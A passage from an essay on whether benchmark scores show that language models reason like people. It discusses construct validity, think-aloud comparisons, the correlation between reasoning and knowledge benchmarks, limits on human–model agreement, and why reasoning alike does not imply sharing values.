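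Wang and colleagues tested eight models on multiple-choice science questions. The models' average Alignment Scores correlated strongly with their results on three other benchmarks (0.83 to 0.88), which the researchers regard as support for the measure. But the score differs only slightly between weak and strong models. On questions with three-step reference chains, Falcon-7B got 23% right, about what guessing would give, and scored 73. GPT-4o got 93% right and scored 79. A correlation with accuracy also can't show that models reason like people, since the ideal reasoner in the syllogism study was perfectly accurate but not very humanlike.

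For *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs*, Li, Kargupta and colleagues (2025) collected 1,346 transcripts of people thinking aloud as they worked on 30 problems, such as working out why a close friend is slow to answer texts. Fifteen models solved the same problems in writing. GPT-4.1 then scored each transcript for 28 elements of reasoning drawn from cognitive science, including checking a step, working backwards from the goal and assessing one's own knowledge. Each element scored 0 if absent, 1 if partly present and 2 if clearly present.

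The models' reasoning included every element that people used, and mostly the same elements were associated with success in both groups. After adjustment for length, 25 of the 28 elements were more common in the models. People more often considered their circumstances and their own limits. On diagnosis and case-analysis problems, people usually began by picking out the important features, while models usually started building a solution straight away.

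People and models differed most when they failed. On the scale from 0 to 2, people's logical coherence averaged 1.81 in correct attempts and 1.02 in incorrect ones, while the models' coherence fell by only 0.18. When people were going wrong, they also talked more about their own limits, for instance by saying they weren't good at this kind of problem. Models checked their steps far less in failed attempts than in successful ones. If this holds generally, it is easier to tell from the reasoning when a person has gone wrong than when a model has.

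The comparison has several weaknesses. Li and colleagues point out that speech leaves out steps people find obvious. Labels such as "forward chaining" or "sequential organization" can also describe very different trains of thought. The marking may have favoured the models, too. The published averages imply that about 38% of the human attempts were marked correct, compared with about 79% of the models'. For problems without a checkable answer, GPT-4.1 judged responses by comparing them with one written by Claude Sonnet 4.5. If the researchers marked the human answers in the same way, people could have lost marks for answering differently from a language model. The problems also didn't test deduction, so the results may not apply to logic benchmarks.

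### What an equal score means

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what it is said to measure. *Measuring what matters* (2025), a review of 445 articles from leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, states that a high score on a benchmark that lacks construct validity "may be irrelevant or even misleading". According to the review, researchers who don't notice that a task is only weakly linked to the ability it is meant to test can make poorly supported claims and misdirect research. The review calls for better reporting and offers benchmark designers a checklist.

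A test can be valid for people but not for models. A vocabulary test is a fair guide to how much a person has read, because people learn most of their words by reading or listening and have few other ways to do well on the test. A dictionary program would get full marks without having read anything.

Strong models now make almost no errors on exams such as the LSAT. Human candidates have limited time and memory, so a high score usually means that they can follow an unfamiliar argument. It also suggests that they have related abilities, since these tend to go together in people. A model's high score could come from the same ability or from heavy practice and cues in the answer options, and the research that validated the exam on people doesn't show which.

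One check is whether the same questions are hard for models and people. Llama 2 matched the average human score on syllogisms but fails this check, so the two averages mean different things. If the order of difficulty were the same, equal scores would be better evidence of a similar ability, though still not of similar reasoning steps.

Another check is whether a benchmark's results differ from those of tests for something else. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compared the rankings of 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Rankings on reasoning benchmarks were often as close to those on knowledge benchmarks as to one another. The paper also predicted models' answers to individual questions, using either one ability score per model for a pair of benchmarks or a separate score for each benchmark. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, separate scores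 improved the predictions by 0.011 when one benchmark was labelled reasoning and the other knowledge, and by 0.016 when both were labelled reasoning. By this measure, the reasoning benchmarks differed from one another at least as much as from tests of knowledge.

This finding means that a high rank on a reasoning benchmark is weak evidence of reasoning in particular. It doesn't show that models answer reasoning questions by recalling facts, because, as Desai and colleagues note, one general ability may drive performance on many benchmarks. Similarly, people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even though remembering and deducing are different activities.

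The format of a test also matters. Among benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, a shared format predicted similar rankings of models about twice as strongly as a shared subject (coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138). The formats were multiple choice, free answers matched to a key, and free answers marked by a language model. Two multiple-choice exams may therefore rank models similarly partly because they share a format.

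### Useful scores and fallible people

Someone who wants a model to review contracts may not care whether it reasons like a lawyer. If models with higher benchmark scores make fewer mistakes when reviewing contracts, the scores are useful however the models achieve them. This is a good argument against dismissing benchmarks altogether, but it needs evidence from contract review, and it applies only to work similar to what has already been checked. Our experience of other people helps us guess how a human lawyer will handle an unusual clause, but we have much less basis for guessing what a model will do, because it may have reached the same score differently.

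People's reasoning also depends on content and format, so finding the same dependence in a model's answers isn't enough to conclude that it can't reason. In the selection task, a classic experiment, people decide which cards to turn over to test a rule such as "if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other". Most fail, yet many succeed with a familiar rule of the same form, such as one about who is old enough to drink. We don't usually conclude that those who fail the first version can't reason about "if". In the linguistics puzzles of Khouja and colleagues, people also did somewhat worse when the language had a strange spelling.

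But this reply supports the claim of likeness only if models and people make mistakes on the same changes. A model that fails when "in front of" becomes "behind" may have a weakness that few people share. To check, researchers have to give people the altered questions too, which most of the perturbation studies did not do.

### Evidence for a claim of cognitive alignment

Anyone who claims that a model reasons like people should first say whether they mean its conclusions, its errors or its steps. They then need human answers to the same questions under similar conditions, including many questions that people get wrong. It would also help to compare the model with an ideal reasoner, as in the syllogism study, and with a model of the same accuracy whose errors are random. Only agreement with people beyond that of the random-error model suggests a shared pattern of mistakes.

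Disagreement among people limits how often any model can agree with them. If 70% of people answer yes to a question and 30% answer no, two people chosen at random agree 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). A model that always gives the majority answer agrees with a random person 70% of the time, and no model can do better. An agreement rate of 65% could therefore be very high or quite low, depending on how much people differ.

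To show that a model makes human errors for human reasons, researchers would need new problems on which a theory of human reasoning predicts a particular mistake, because the model's training data may discuss well-known fallacies. Showing that models and people follow the same steps would take more evidence, since both a chain of thought and a person's spoken account can leave out what led to the answer. Researchers could supply a hint or remove a premise and see whether it changes both groups' answers in the same way. Even if it did, quite different processes could still produce the similar behaviour.

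### Why reasoning alike doesn't mean valuing alike

A model that reasons correctly may still not share human values, because logic determines what follows from a set of premises but not what to aim for. A pharmacist and a poisoner who differ only in what they want can infer by the same steps that two drugs together will stop a patient's heart. The pharmacist then refuses to dispense them, while the poisoner looks for a way to do so.

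Likeness to human reasoning doesn't show what a model's aims are either, because people with opposed values fall for the same fallacies and reject the same odd inferences about telling the truth or lying. A model could match all of these judgements and share the aims of any of these people, or of none of them.

Tests meant to measure values can also measure reasoning. Desai and colleagues found that model rankings on ethics benchmarks were closer to rankings on capability tests than to one another. They found something similar for BBQ, a test of social bias, when it is scored by accuracy. In one BBQ question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model must identify which of them is strong. The right answer is that the text doesn't give enough information to decide. A model that picks John may be biased or may just have read carelessly. A model that answers correctly shows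 that it can tell what follows from a sentence, but it could still favour men when the facts allow either choice.
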